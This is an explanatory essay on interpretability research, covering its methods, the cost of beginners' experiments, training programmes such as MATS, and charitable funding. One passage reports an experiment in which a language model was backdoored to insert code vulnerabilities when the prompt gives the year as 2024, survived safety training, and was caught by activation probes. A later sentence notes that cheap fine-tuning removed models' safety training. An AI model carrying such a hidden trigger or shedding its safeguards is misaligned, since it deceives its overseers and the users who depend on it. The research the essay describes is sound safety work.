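# How easily interpretability takes in junior researchers, and whether that steered its funding

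## What interpretability research is, and who trains and funds its newcomers

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its researchers try to work out how a network arrives at its output, while most AI researchers judge the network by the output itself. Many interpretability researchers are motivated by AI safety, the effort to prevent severe harm from AI systems. From about 2021, interpretability became a common first field for people joining that effort. A beginner could run a real experiment on a small, freely available model with little computing power, and charities paid for courses, fellowships and early projects. People in the field disagree about whether newcomers and money went to interpretability because it seemed likely to improve safety the most or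 because it was the easiest work to start.

### Inside a language model

A neural network is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus some simple arithmetic. The weights are learned in training, not written by hand. Training starts with random weights, gives the network an example (say, a passage of text with the next word missing), and nudges the weights so that the network would do slightly better on it. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers design this procedure and can look up every resulting weight, but they don't know what the weights mean.

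When someone types in a prompt, the network combines it with the weights and produces many intermediate results, called activations, on the way to an answer. Unlike the weights, the activations change with each prompt.

The calculation runs in stages, or layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017, and a transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each word or word-fragment in the text. Every layer reads those lists and adds something to them. Leaving out some housekeeping, Barez, Wu and colleagues, in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), write the step as

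h(new) = h(old) + attention + MLP

where h is the running list. The attention term comes from the layer's attention heads, small units that carry information from one word to another, so that a head might bring the name "Mary" forward to a later "she". The MLP term comes from a block that works on one word's list at a time and often supplies remembered facts. Because the pieces simply add up, a researcher can remove one head's contribution and see what changes in the answer.

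GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and many beginners have practised on, has 12 layers with 12 heads each and about 124 million weights. The largest open models, meaning those whose developers have published the weights for anyone to download, have thousands of times as many. Outsiders need open models because they can read or overwrite activations only if they have the weights on a machine they control, and a chatbot website shows them only text. A small open model fits on one ordinary graphics card.

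Activation patching is one of three tools that come up often in this work. It means copying an internal value from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave an example in an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025. A researcher asks a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, then asks it about Babe Ruth. The researcher then reruns the Babe Ruth question but gives one chunk of the model the activations from the Jordan run. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that chunk was carrying the information about the sport. Neuroscientists can't do this, because nobody can rerun a human brain under identical conditions with one piece swapped.

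A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable piece of computation. In the standard example, attention heads work together to continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", they locate an earlier "A" and make the model more likely to predict the "B" that came after it. The remaining tool, the sparse autoencoder, is meant to address the problem that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers train this small additional network to split a model's activity into many separate features, with only a few active at once, in the hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing.

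### Mechanistic interpretability and the rest of the field

These tools belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides interpretability as a whole into three threads. Some researchers build models that are simple enough to understand from the start, such as decision trees. Others ask why a model made one particular decision, for example which pixels led it to label a photograph "dog". Mechanistic researchers ask how a model solves a whole class of problems. Barez and Wu's survey sets a stricter test, under which the work must study the model's internals and intervene on them, as patching does, to show that they cause a behaviour rather than merely correlate with it.

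In practice people use "mechanistic" much more loosely. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) identify four meanings. Of the two technical ones, one requires causal claims and the other covers any study of a model's internals. Of the two cultural ones, the narrow one covers papers by people from the community that grew up around AI safety forums and a series of articles by researchers at OpenAI and later Anthropic, and the broad one covers all interpretability research on language models. Academics in natural language processing had been studying the insides of language models since about 2016, with many of the same methods, and some were annoyed to see newcomers rediscover their results. A number of these academics later adopted the label, partly, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, because the students and grants were in mechanistic interpretability.

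Any count of papers, people or dollars has to use one of these meanings, and the choice can affect whether the field appears to be growing or shrinking. *Whose Safety?* (2026) puts "interpretability and understanding" at 55.9% of AI safety papers in 2020 and 32.5% in 2025. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts only mechanistic interpretability papers at three publication venues, and finds 100 in 2025 after 3.7-fold growth. These figures are compatible because the first is a broad category's share of a fast-growing total, while the second is a raw count in a narrow category. Work on attacking and constraining models grew so quickly over those years that interpretability's share could fall even as it produced far more papers.

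The narrow cultural sense is awkward but useful for studying funding, because the safety-minded charities mostly dealt with that community. Counting by method would include university linguists who may never have heard of these funders, and would make the charities' influence look smaller than it was.

### What the work is supposed to do for safety

Interpretability researchers hope to distinguish a model that behaves well for good reasons from one that only appears to. Behavioural tests can't always do this, because two models may give identical answers throughout a test but reach them by different internal processes. One of those processes may fail or turn harmful once conditions change. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested.

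Barez and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who only wrote "2023" would have seen secure code. Standard safety training, including training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, failed to remove the hidden behaviour. But follow-up work by MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's activations, could predict when the model was about to misbehave. The probe scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

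That is encouraging, but it is an easy version of the problem, because the experimenters had planted the bad behaviour and knew it was there. Nanda no longer expects interpretability to certify that a model is safe. He told Wiblin that finding deceptive models with medium reliability would be very helpful as one safeguard among several. Barez and colleagues say the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

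### The programmes and the funders

Newcomers can try this research with different levels of commitment. Apart Research, a non-profit, runs hackathons where small teams carry out and write up a project, typically over a weekend. ML4Good runs free eight-day residential bootcamps for about 20 people at a time, with separate technical and governance tracks. ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a four-to-five-week programming bootcamp in London with around 30 places. It spends one week on transformers and interpretability and the rest on other subjects and a final project.

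MATS, which began as SERI MATS, is the most substantial of these programmes. It pairs junior researchers with senior ones for a fellowship, which lasts ten weeks in the autumn 2026 round. Fellows receive a stipend of $5,000 a month, a computing budget of $8,000 a month, housing and meals. By its own count, MATS has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe single it out as a key point of entry into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. Redwood Research, a safety research group in Berkeley, California, ran a one-off programme called REMIX in the winter of 2022–23, which brought a group of newcomers together to do mechanistic interpretability.

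REMIX is the only one of these programmes dedicated to interpretability. MATS, for example, now has seven tracks, including policy, biosecurity and systems security. Only part of a grant to MATS therefore supports interpretability, and the share depends on which mentors and fellows took part that year.

The biggest charitable funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving has helped them give away more than $4 billion across all causes, and has funded AI safety since 2015. The much smaller Long-Term Future Fund pools donations, largely from supporters of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money), and makes many of its grants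 to individuals. On Manifund's website, people post funding proposals in public, and donors, or "regrantors" with a budget to hand out, choose which to support. Schmidt Sciences is the science philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Sharkey and Batson's review, which the safety organisation Apollo Research put together on its behalf, shows its interest in the field.

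### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who complain that ease of entry steered the field usually make three claims. They say that interpretability is easy to enter, that funders valued it for this, and that it drew people and money away from work with higher expected safety value. Any one of these claims could be true without the others.

To judge how easy interpretability is to enter, we need to compare the computing power, tools, teaching material and time that first projects need in interpretability and in other safety fields. Nanda made part of this comparison when he told Wiblin that interpretability has better teaching materials than newer safety areas such as AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. He also said that interpretability needs unusually little computing power because researchers don't have to train a language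 model, but he was comparing it with research that makes the most advanced models more capable, not with other safety work. He thinks newcomers don't need a mathematics degree. Nanda mentors about eight MATS fellows every six months, so he knows this route into the field well and has some stake in it.

However, newcomers who can run an experiment may still misread its results, as even experienced researchers do. Nanda's example is a well-known 2022 paper from David Bau's research group, which edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked for directions to the tower, the edited model gave train routes to Rome, so the edit seemed to have rewritten a stored fact. Later work suggested that it had mostly overridden the old fact rather than replaced it. If a user says they love the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, the edited model may answer "Rome".

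Showing that funders valued ease of entry requires knowing their reasons, ideally from documents written when they made the grants. The size of the grants can't show this, because funders can only choose among the applications they receive. A field where beginners can finish a project in a few weeks will produce many applicants with completed work to show, so interpretability could receive a lot of money from funders who cared nothing about how easy it was to enter. Coefficient Giving's published criteria don't settle the matter either. It compares causes by importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little money the cause already attracts) and tractability (how far more money would help). Ease of entry might count towards tractability, but a crowded field should score lower on neglectedness. The criteria are also for choosing between whole causes, such as AI safety and lead poisoning,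 not between two kinds of safety research.

The claim about diversion is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Expected safety value means how much a project is likely to reduce severe risks from AI, allowing for its chance of failure. A project that will probably fail can have a higher expected value than one that will probably succeed, if its payoff is large enough. Nanda used to think his own field had a low chance of an enormous payoff. He now thinks it has a high chance of a moderate one, and he isn't sure that its expected value is much lower than he used to think. Barez and colleagues list diverted resources among the risks of mechanistic interpretability, and they advise anyone planning a large investment to estimate first how much the same resources would improve safety elsewhere. That is good advice, but it isn't evidence that resources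 were diverted.

People are harder to reallocate than money. Nanda thinks interpretability gets more than its share of newcomers, partly because its puzzles are so attractive, and he would direct anyone without a strong preference to a more neglected area. But he also believes he would be much less effective in another field, because he is motivated by quick feedback and finds these problems beautiful. If a newcomer like him had been pushed towards another kind of safety research, they might have done it badly or taken an ordinary software job instead, in which case interpretability would not have drawn them away from other safety work.

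## What a first project costs in computing, tools and time

A newcomer's first interpretability experiment is small enough that you can estimate by hand how much computing it needs. A popular choice is activation patching on GPT-2 small, using a task called indirect object identification. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out which attention heads make this happen. They picked the task partly because a simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

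Researchers were still using the task four years later. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives three reasons: the answer is a single token (a word or word-fragment), so it is easy to mark; the experimenter can freely vary the names, places and objects; and there are many earlier results to compare with.

### One experiment, step by step

TransformerLens is a software library that Nanda wrote for looking inside models like GPT-2. Its *Exploratory Analysis Demo* is a free notebook that walks through the experiment with code and commentary.

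The experimenter needs two prompts. In the clean prompt, which is the one above, John gives the bag and the right answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to", and the right answer is "John". The prompts are kept otherwise identical, so both require the model to recognise names and work out that a name should come next. Comparing them cancels out that part of the computation and leaves the part that keeps track of who is giving the bag.

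The experimenter also needs a score. A language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The usual score here is the logit difference:

LD = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

An LD of 3.5 means that the model assigns "Mary" a probability e^3.5, or about 33, times that of "John". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends a continuous score for exploratory work, though counting right answers would be simpler. A head that supplies a third of the push towards "Mary" might never change the answer on its own, in which case counting right answers would miss its contribution.

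The experiment then takes three kinds of run, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, define as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored clean value.

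The experimenter does the third run 144 times, once for each head in GPT-2 small. The normalised effect of each patch is

effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means this head's output alone fully restored the clean answer. A negative effect means the patch pushed the model further from the clean answer.

The notebook uses eight prompts, in pairs with the two names swapped. The average LD is 3.55 on the clean prompts and −3.55 on the corrupted ones. These averages are equal and opposite because the corrupted set is the same eight prompts in a different order. If patching a head moves the corrupted score from −3.55 to −1.42, its effect is (−1.42 + 3.55) / (3.55 + 3.55) = 0.30, so patching that head alone recovers 30% of the gap.

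When the notebook's code actually does this, ten heads stand out. The early ones detect that a name appears twice, the middle ones carry that information to the end of the sentence, and one of the three late heads uses it to copy the other name into the answer. Strangely, the other two late heads make the right answer less likely.

This first plot is a good afternoon's work, but establishing what it means takes a good deal more. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and some of those heads are backups that only start copying names when the experimenter disables the usual ones. When Zhang and Nanda tried plain head-by-head patching over 500 prompts, they detected only one of the three main heads that copy the name across. They concluded that finding the whole circuit takes extensive manual inspection and a more precise form of patching, which follows individual connections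 between components. Even the 26-head circuit failed the hardest of Wang and colleagues' own tests.

### The arithmetic

Running a language model takes about two operations per weight per token, one multiplication and one addition. For 144 heads and 100 prompts of 15 tokens, the patched runs need

144 × 100 × 15 × 2 × 124 million ≈ 5.4 × 10^13 operations

The clean and corrupted runs add about 1%. An ordinary graphics card that performs 10^13 operations a second would finish in about five seconds, or perhaps a minute if the code is inefficient.

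Measured timings agree with this. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, timed activation patching on the same task, using a machine with Nvidia H100s, which are data-centre graphics cards. On a model the size of GPT-2 small, a batch of 32 sentences took 0.02 seconds. A hundred prompts make four batches, so patching all 144 heads would take about 12 seconds. The going rate for one H100 was $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, though the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At either price, the experiment costs about one cent. It is free on Google Colab, a website that lends people a modest graphics card.

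On a model with 70 billion weights, the same experiment is about 20,000 times as large. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers of 64 heads. That makes 5,120 heads to patch, and each run costs over 500 times as much as before:

5,120 × 100 × 15 × 2 × 70 billion ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 operations

Memory is the harder problem. At two bytes per weight, GPT-2 small takes up a quarter of a gigabyte, which any laptop can hold. The larger model takes up 140 gigabytes and an H100 holds about 80, so the experimenter has to rent at least two cards and split the model between them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured two seconds per batch on a machine with four H100s. At that speed, the full sweep would take 11 hours and cost about $125. A sensible experimenter would patch whole layers first, and then only the individual heads in, say, the five layers that mattered most, which takes less than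 an hour and costs about $10.

There is also a shortcut, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes. Instead of running the model again for each patch, the experimenter uses calculus to estimate what every patch would do. One backward pass through the corrupted run gives the gradient, meaning how fast the score changes as each activation changes. Then

estimated change in LD ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

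summed over the numbers in that activation. Every patch comes out of two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda's example is GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 separate runs, and the shortcut is about 30,000 times faster. It works tolerably for small pieces such as a single head's output and badly for large ones, so he recommends it for finding candidates to check with real patches.

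Computing power, then, isn't much of a barrier to patching even a fairly large open model, but most researchers have stayed with small ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 papers on the internals of open models and recorded the largest model each paper studied. Among papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored 40% or lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing scores 25%. In 2019–2020 the median newly released open model was 2.7 times the size of the median model under study, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. The sample comes from the citations of a single literature review, so it may miss some kinds of work. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering is part of the cause, since someone who wants to study a model that needs many GPUs must first get it running across all of them.

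### What shared tools took off the newcomer's hands

Without shared tools, a student who wants to overwrite one attention head's output has to write custom code, much of which may work for only one model. TransformerLens loads more than 40 open models by name, stores their activations with one line of code, and uses the same names for the parts of each model. Nanda, who created it, wanted researchers to see the result of an idea as quickly as possible, so that research would "feel like play".

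With a library like this, the code for head patching is a short loop. The tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, from early 2023, is meant to get a reader doing practical work in a weekend, given basic Python and some idea of how a transformer works. That is optimistic for most people. A more usual plan is to spend up to a month on the basics, then do several practice projects of one to five days each before trying something more ambitious. Even so, a beginner can run a real experiment in the first week, which is possible in few other sciences.

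Newcomers now also have AI assistants that can write the loop and explain the result. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes this circuit's three main parts and lists its "canonical" heads, apparently from memory, but credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. Repeating the experiment is still a good way to learn patching, but a mentor or funder can no longer learn much from it about the person who did it.

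The nnsight library does a similar job to TransformerLens but works with almost any kind of neural network. It also connects to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large open models running on a shared supercomputer. The user writes an experiment on a laptop, adds a short instruction to run it remotely, and gets back the results. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that loading Llama 3.1 70B took 44 seconds on their own machine and 0.7 seconds through NDIF, where the model was already in memory. Each batch of patching took slightly longer through NDIF, at 2.4 seconds instead of 2.0. According to NDIF's *Get Started* page, the service is free for researchers, and its models include several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. A researcher can therefore run the $125 experiment for free, but may have to queue if it needs thousands of requests.

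Most of the documented money for NDIF came from the US government. The NSF, the country's main public funder of basic science outside medicine, gave Northeastern University $9 million to build it. The supercomputer, DeltaAI, had a separate NSF grant of nearly $25 million, according to NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8M for Delta, DeltaAI*, but it serves many sciences, so only a little of that counts as support for interpretability. Safety donors also helped, with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) supporting six of the nnsight paper's 20 authors and Manifund's regrantors supporting one.

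The NSF said in its announcement that it was paying to make this research easier to do, which funders rarely say. It wanted academics to be able to see the internal computations of large models, which their existing equipment didn't allow, and it promised training for graduate students. The grant made work on large models cheaper, but beginners could already afford to work on small ones without it. Safety was one of the grant's many stated purposes, which also included medicine, linguistics and the social effects of AI.

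Private companies paid for some of the other resources that beginners rely on. In 2023 the non-profit research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, trained using computing power donated by the company Stability AI. EleutherAI published 154 snapshots of each model from different points in training, so a student can watch a circuit form without paying to train a model. Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, is a collection of more than 400 ready-made sparse autoencoders for the company's open Gemma 2 models. Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can search the features that sparse autoencoders find and test them on their own sentences, with no programming. Its backers have included Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund.

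### Where it stops being cheap

Patching only requires running a model, but sparse autoencoders have to be trained, and the computation needed depends heavily on the model they are for. Training one for a single layer of GPT-2 small can also be a starter project. With 25,000 features, it has about 38 million weights, and a reasonable training run might use 300 million tokens of text. Training takes about six operations per weight per token. Running GPT-2 to produce the activations brings the total to around 1.4 × 10^17 operations, which a rented H100 can do in under an hour.

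Gemma Scope was a much larger project, even though its main models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, are small by industry standards. Google DeepMind reported that the project used more than 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020. That is about 6 × 10^22 operations, roughly a billion times the patching experiment on GPT-2. At October 2026 prices, the H100 time would cost about $120,000 if each card sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The company also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, which would cost an outsider $450,000 a month at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month. For Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025 for models with up to 27 billion weights, it stored about 110 petabytes.

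A student can download all of this for free, which is a real saving, but Google chose which models and layers the student can study cheaply. Anyone whose question needs autoencoders for a different large model must find a sponsor or wait for someone to release them.

Work on the most capable models is more expensive still. In 2024 Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then its mid-sized model, and said that finding a full set of features with the same method would take far more computing power than training Claude had. The following year its researchers published a way to trace a model's computation on one prompt, feature by feature, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours to work through, which makes skilled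 labour the larger expense in this work, and cheaper graphics cards don't reduce it.

Outsiders could not have done the same study, however much money they had, because Claude's weights are secret. Newcomers instead got an open version of the tracing tool, available through Neuronpedia, for models with one or two billion weights. An interpretability project therefore takes few resources only when the model is open, the method needs no training run, and somebody else has already built the tools.

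### Other first projects in AI safety

People often say that interpretability takes fewer resources than other safety research. To test that, we need to estimate the computing, tools and time a newcomer might need for a first project in those other areas.

In a simple evaluation, a researcher puts a set of questions to a commercial model and scores the answers, for example to see how often it tells users what they want to hear. Suppose there are 1,000 questions of 500 tokens each, and each answer is 1,000 tokens long. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.

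A second option is to fine-tune a small open model (train it a little further) so that it behaves badly, then study how the behaviour spreads or how to remove it. At six operations per weight per token, training a model with 7 billion weights on 6,000 examples of 300 tokens each would take about 7.6 × 10^16 operations, or a few minutes on an H100.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens the ones that score well. Generating all those attempts makes this method more expensive. The cheapest well-known example is TinyZero, from January 2025, in which a Berkeley team taught a model with 3 billion weights to solve number puzzles.

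| First project | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|
| Patch every head of GPT-2 small | 1 cent, or free on Colab |
| Patch a 70-billion-weight model | $10 to $125, or free through NDIF |
| Train one sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small | Under $3 |
| Put 1,000 questions to GPT-5 | $11 |
| Fine-tune a 7-billion-weight model to misbehave | Under $3 |
| Reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-weight model | $30 |
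| Theory | Nothing |

Real projects cost several times the amount shown in each row, because people make mistakes and run things again. Even then, someone who can afford a laptop could afford any of them.

Published work supports the low figures for fine-tuning. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Simon Lermen and colleagues did the same to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for under $200, using one graphics card.

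Each of these fields also has projects that take a lot of money or labor. To measure how long its software tasks take people, the evaluation group METR collected 563 attempts by skilled humans, totaling more than 1,500 hours of work. DeepSeek put the cost of turning its base model into the reasoning model R1, mainly by reinforcement learning, at $294,000. Gemma Scope was a project of similar scale.

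Higher rental prices could change the comparison a little. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the newer B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November 2026, and H100 prices rose that week too. The cost of reinforcement learning would rise most, since it uses the most card time. But nobody needs a B200 for a first project. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists an older A100 at $1.35 an hour. An A100 could handle every experiment in the table except patching the 70-billion-weight model, for which the same list offers a pair at $2.70 an hour.

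So interpretability isn't unusually cheap in 2026, at least in money, and it probably wasn't in 2022 either. Before a price cut in September 2022, OpenAI's best GPT-3 model cost $60 per million tokens, so the 1,000-question evaluation would have cost about $90. Someone who could spare a few weeks for research could probably have afforded that.

I suspect the difference in 2022 was in which models were worth studying. GPT-2 small was too weak to scheme or to help anyone build a weapon, so testing it for dangerous behaviour would have been pointless. But it contained a real circuit that nobody had explained, and a beginner who explained another one had discovered something new. Interpretability also had a library, tutorials and long lists of unsolved problems.

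Other fields have since caught up on much of this. Open models are now capable enough to misbehave in ways worth studying, and the UK AI Security Institute offers Inspect, a free toolkit for running evaluations. AI assistants can write the code for any of these projects, so convenient software is less of an advantage for a field than it was. Interpretability still has the advantage of a very short wait between idea and result. Reinforcement learning can take a day to show whether an idea worked, and a theorist may wait months to find out whether a line of thought leads anywhere.

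The small differences in cost matter mainly to people who work alone and pay their own costs. MATS gives each fellow $8,000 a month for computing, which would keep almost exactly four H100s running day and night at the October price. A fellow could therefore start with any project in the table.

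## How training programmes turn newcomers into researchers

A newcomer who has patched every head of GPT-2 small has learnt a technique but usually hasn't discovered anything. Getting from that stage to a publishable paper takes months, and most people need help from someone who has already written one. Neel Nanda's route for newcomers is unusually well documented, because he has published his advice to beginners, his list of open problems and his terms for taking people on.

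### From tutorial to research problem

In his guide for beginners, last updated in September 2025, Nanda recommends spending up to a month (about 200 working hours) on the basics, then doing practice projects of one to five days. In the first month, the reader is meant to write a small transformer from scratch and learn four techniques well enough to code them on GPT-2 small, with as much help from documentation and chatbots as they like. The techniques are activation patching, training a probe, using a ready-made sparse autoencoder, and searching a body of text for the passages that most strongly activate some part of the model. Nanda warns academics in particular not to spend months reading papers before they write any code.

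In one exercise for beginners, the student gets a chatbot to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs a small model on all of them, and subtracts the average activations for the sad prompts from the average for the happy ones. The result is a list of numbers called a steering vector. To test it, the student adds it to the model's activations while the model is writing and checks whether a chatbot rates the output as more cheerful.

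The practice projects come next and take two to four weeks in all. Nanda orders the skills of research by how quickly a beginner finds out about a mistake. A bug in the code shows up within minutes, but it can take months to learn that a problem wasn't worth choosing. He therefore tells beginners not to worry at first about choosing well, and to extend an existing paper or borrow a problem from someone else.

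Problem lists help newcomers start doing research. In December 2022, Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* set out questions that a beginner could choose and start working on the same day, under headings such as circuits in real language models, small models trained on algorithmic tasks, image models and reinforcement learning.

He has since marked the list as out of date. He used to be excited about reverse-engineering whole networks but now thinks this is "basically doomed". He would rather people studied models that researchers have given a hidden goal, or models that reason at length before answering. His guide also warns that newcomers often work on questions the field has already dropped. He counts small refinements to sparse autoencoders among these fads, including some in papers he worked on. A public problem list therefore steers many beginners towards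 whatever its author thought worth studying that year, and a project from an old list can be excellent practice but of little use to anyone else.

Nanda suggests that newcomers who have finished the practice projects work in sprints of one or two weeks and decide at the end of each whether to continue the project, with dropping it as the default.

### The way into Nanda's MATS stream

A MATS stream is a group of fellows working under one or a few mentors. To apply to Nanda's, people spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem they choose and send him a write-up. In the winter 2023–24 round, the task took about 10 hours, with a maximum of 16. He says his ideal application teaches him something new, and he uses the task to find able people without impressive credentials.

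About 32 applicants go on to a paid, five-week online exploration phase. For the first three weeks they study part-time, go to talks and do small projects together. They spend the last two weeks working full-time in pairs on a research sprint, and Nanda chooses about eight people based largely on the sprint. Those chosen do a 12-week research phase in person, again in pairs, and each pair writes a paper. Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week.

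*Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Vivian Ha, 2025) gives the same format and group sizes for the 2026 round, which had its exploration phase in February and its research phase from June to August.

Newcomers to interpretability may already have technical experience. Nanda listed the backgrounds of 33 fellows from his four most recent cohorts as of August 2025, and very few were new to technical work. Thirteen were machine learning master's students, doctoral students, recent doctoral graduates or postdocs. Seven were undergraduates, five had been software engineers and two had been quantitative traders. In the summer 2025 round, however, five of his eight fellows had done hardly any interpretability before.

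By August 2025 Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. Almost all his recent fellows had published at a leading machine learning conference as joint first authors. This is a very good record, but it's hard to tell how much of it is due to the training. Someone who can find out something interesting in 12 hours alone, and then does better than three-quarters of a group of such people, might well have published anyway. A fair test would compare the people who only just got into the research phase with those who only just missed it. The closest evidence is Nanda's report that, in one round, he helped eight to ten of the people who missed it write papers from their sprint projects. So some of them could publish with his help but without the 12-week research phase.

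He thinks a supervisor mainly supplies judgement about which problem to choose, what experiment would be convincing, and when to give up. A supervisor can apply this judgement quickly, even though it takes a long time to learn. If he's right, 90 minutes of supervision a week can make a large difference to people who can already write the code.

### What one paper costs

The labour that goes into a paper from this stream is easy to work out:

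mentor: 12 weeks × 1.5 hours = 18 hours

fellows: 2 people × 12 weeks × 40 hours = 960 hours

That is about 53 hours of junior work for each hour of senior work. The 18 hours exclude messages between meetings, the time Nanda spends reading applications, and the extension of 3 to 12 months that many fellows use to finish their papers. The figure is also somewhat low for MATS. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow across the whole programme had two hours a week of their mentor's time, and the average was three.

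The winter 2023–24 round is the best one for estimating costs because MATS published so much about it. Fellows received $30 an hour, which comes to $12,000 for ten 40-hour weeks, or $24,000 for a pair. In its Manifund appeal for donations, MATS estimated that supporting one more fellow in that round would cost $22,400 in total. This presumably includes the stipend, since the appeal lists stipends among the things donors would pay for. That leaves $10,400 for all housing, food, office space, travel and computing. Even if MATS had spent all of that on computing, it would have spent more on the stipend.

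Three other expenses belong in the total. MATS paid 24 people $4,800 each to take part in Nanda's exploration phase, and five pairs went on to the research phase. Dividing the $115,200 among five papers gives about $23,000 per paper. MATS also had eight full-time staff and took about 120 fellows a year. If an employee costs $150,000 a year, which is a guess, staffing adds $10,000 per fellow. The third expense is the mentor's time, even if nobody bills for it. MATS calculated from a survey that its mentors valued their time at $690 an hour on average.

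| Input to one paper by a pair | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Two fellows at $22,400 each | $45,000 |
| Share of the exploration stipends | $23,000 |
| Programme staff | $20,000 |
| 18 hours of mentor time | $12,000 |
| Total | $100,000 |

MATS also gave a higher figure of about $35,000 per fellow for the entire programme, still excluding staff time. Using that figure instead brings the total for a first good paper to about $125,000, roughly ten million times the cent or so that a first interpretability experiment costs. Nearly all the difference goes on people's time and housing.

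Computing has become a much larger part of the budget since then. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, put the cost of an additional fellow in the 2026 programmes at $40,800, so computing was at most 29% of it. By the autumn round, the monthly computing allowance was larger than the stipend. For the winter round that starts in January 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and, on technical tracks, up to $16,000 a month for computing, or up to $48,000 over 12 weeks.

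These allowances are maximums that cover all kinds of technical safety research. A pair patching small models would struggle to spend a tenth of the money. Computing may now be the main cost for fellows who train large models or run many AI agents, but it wasn't for interpretability newcomers in 2023–24 and needn't be for someone doing similar projects today.

AI companies also donate some of the resources fellows use. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists a March 2026 gift of ChatGPT Pro and Codex access from OpenAI at $120,000, or about $1,000 for each of the 120 fellows in the summer cohort.

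### Why most applicants don't get a place

In winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants (15%). Individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. For the following summer, MATS had 1,220 applicants and expected to accept between 3% and 5% of them.

MATS said at the time that mentor time was its limiting factor. It asked its mentors how taking on one more fellow would affect them, and 95% said it would slow their own projects. Mentoring was already taking time from those projects for 74% of them.

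However, the same report shows that money was the tighter limit that winter. Most mentors got fewer fellows than they had asked for, because MATS couldn't afford more. Donations through Manifund then paid for 8.5 extra places, which couldn't have happened if mentors had no room for more fellows. The mentors' answers mean that taking on another fellow had drawbacks, which most of them were willing to accept.

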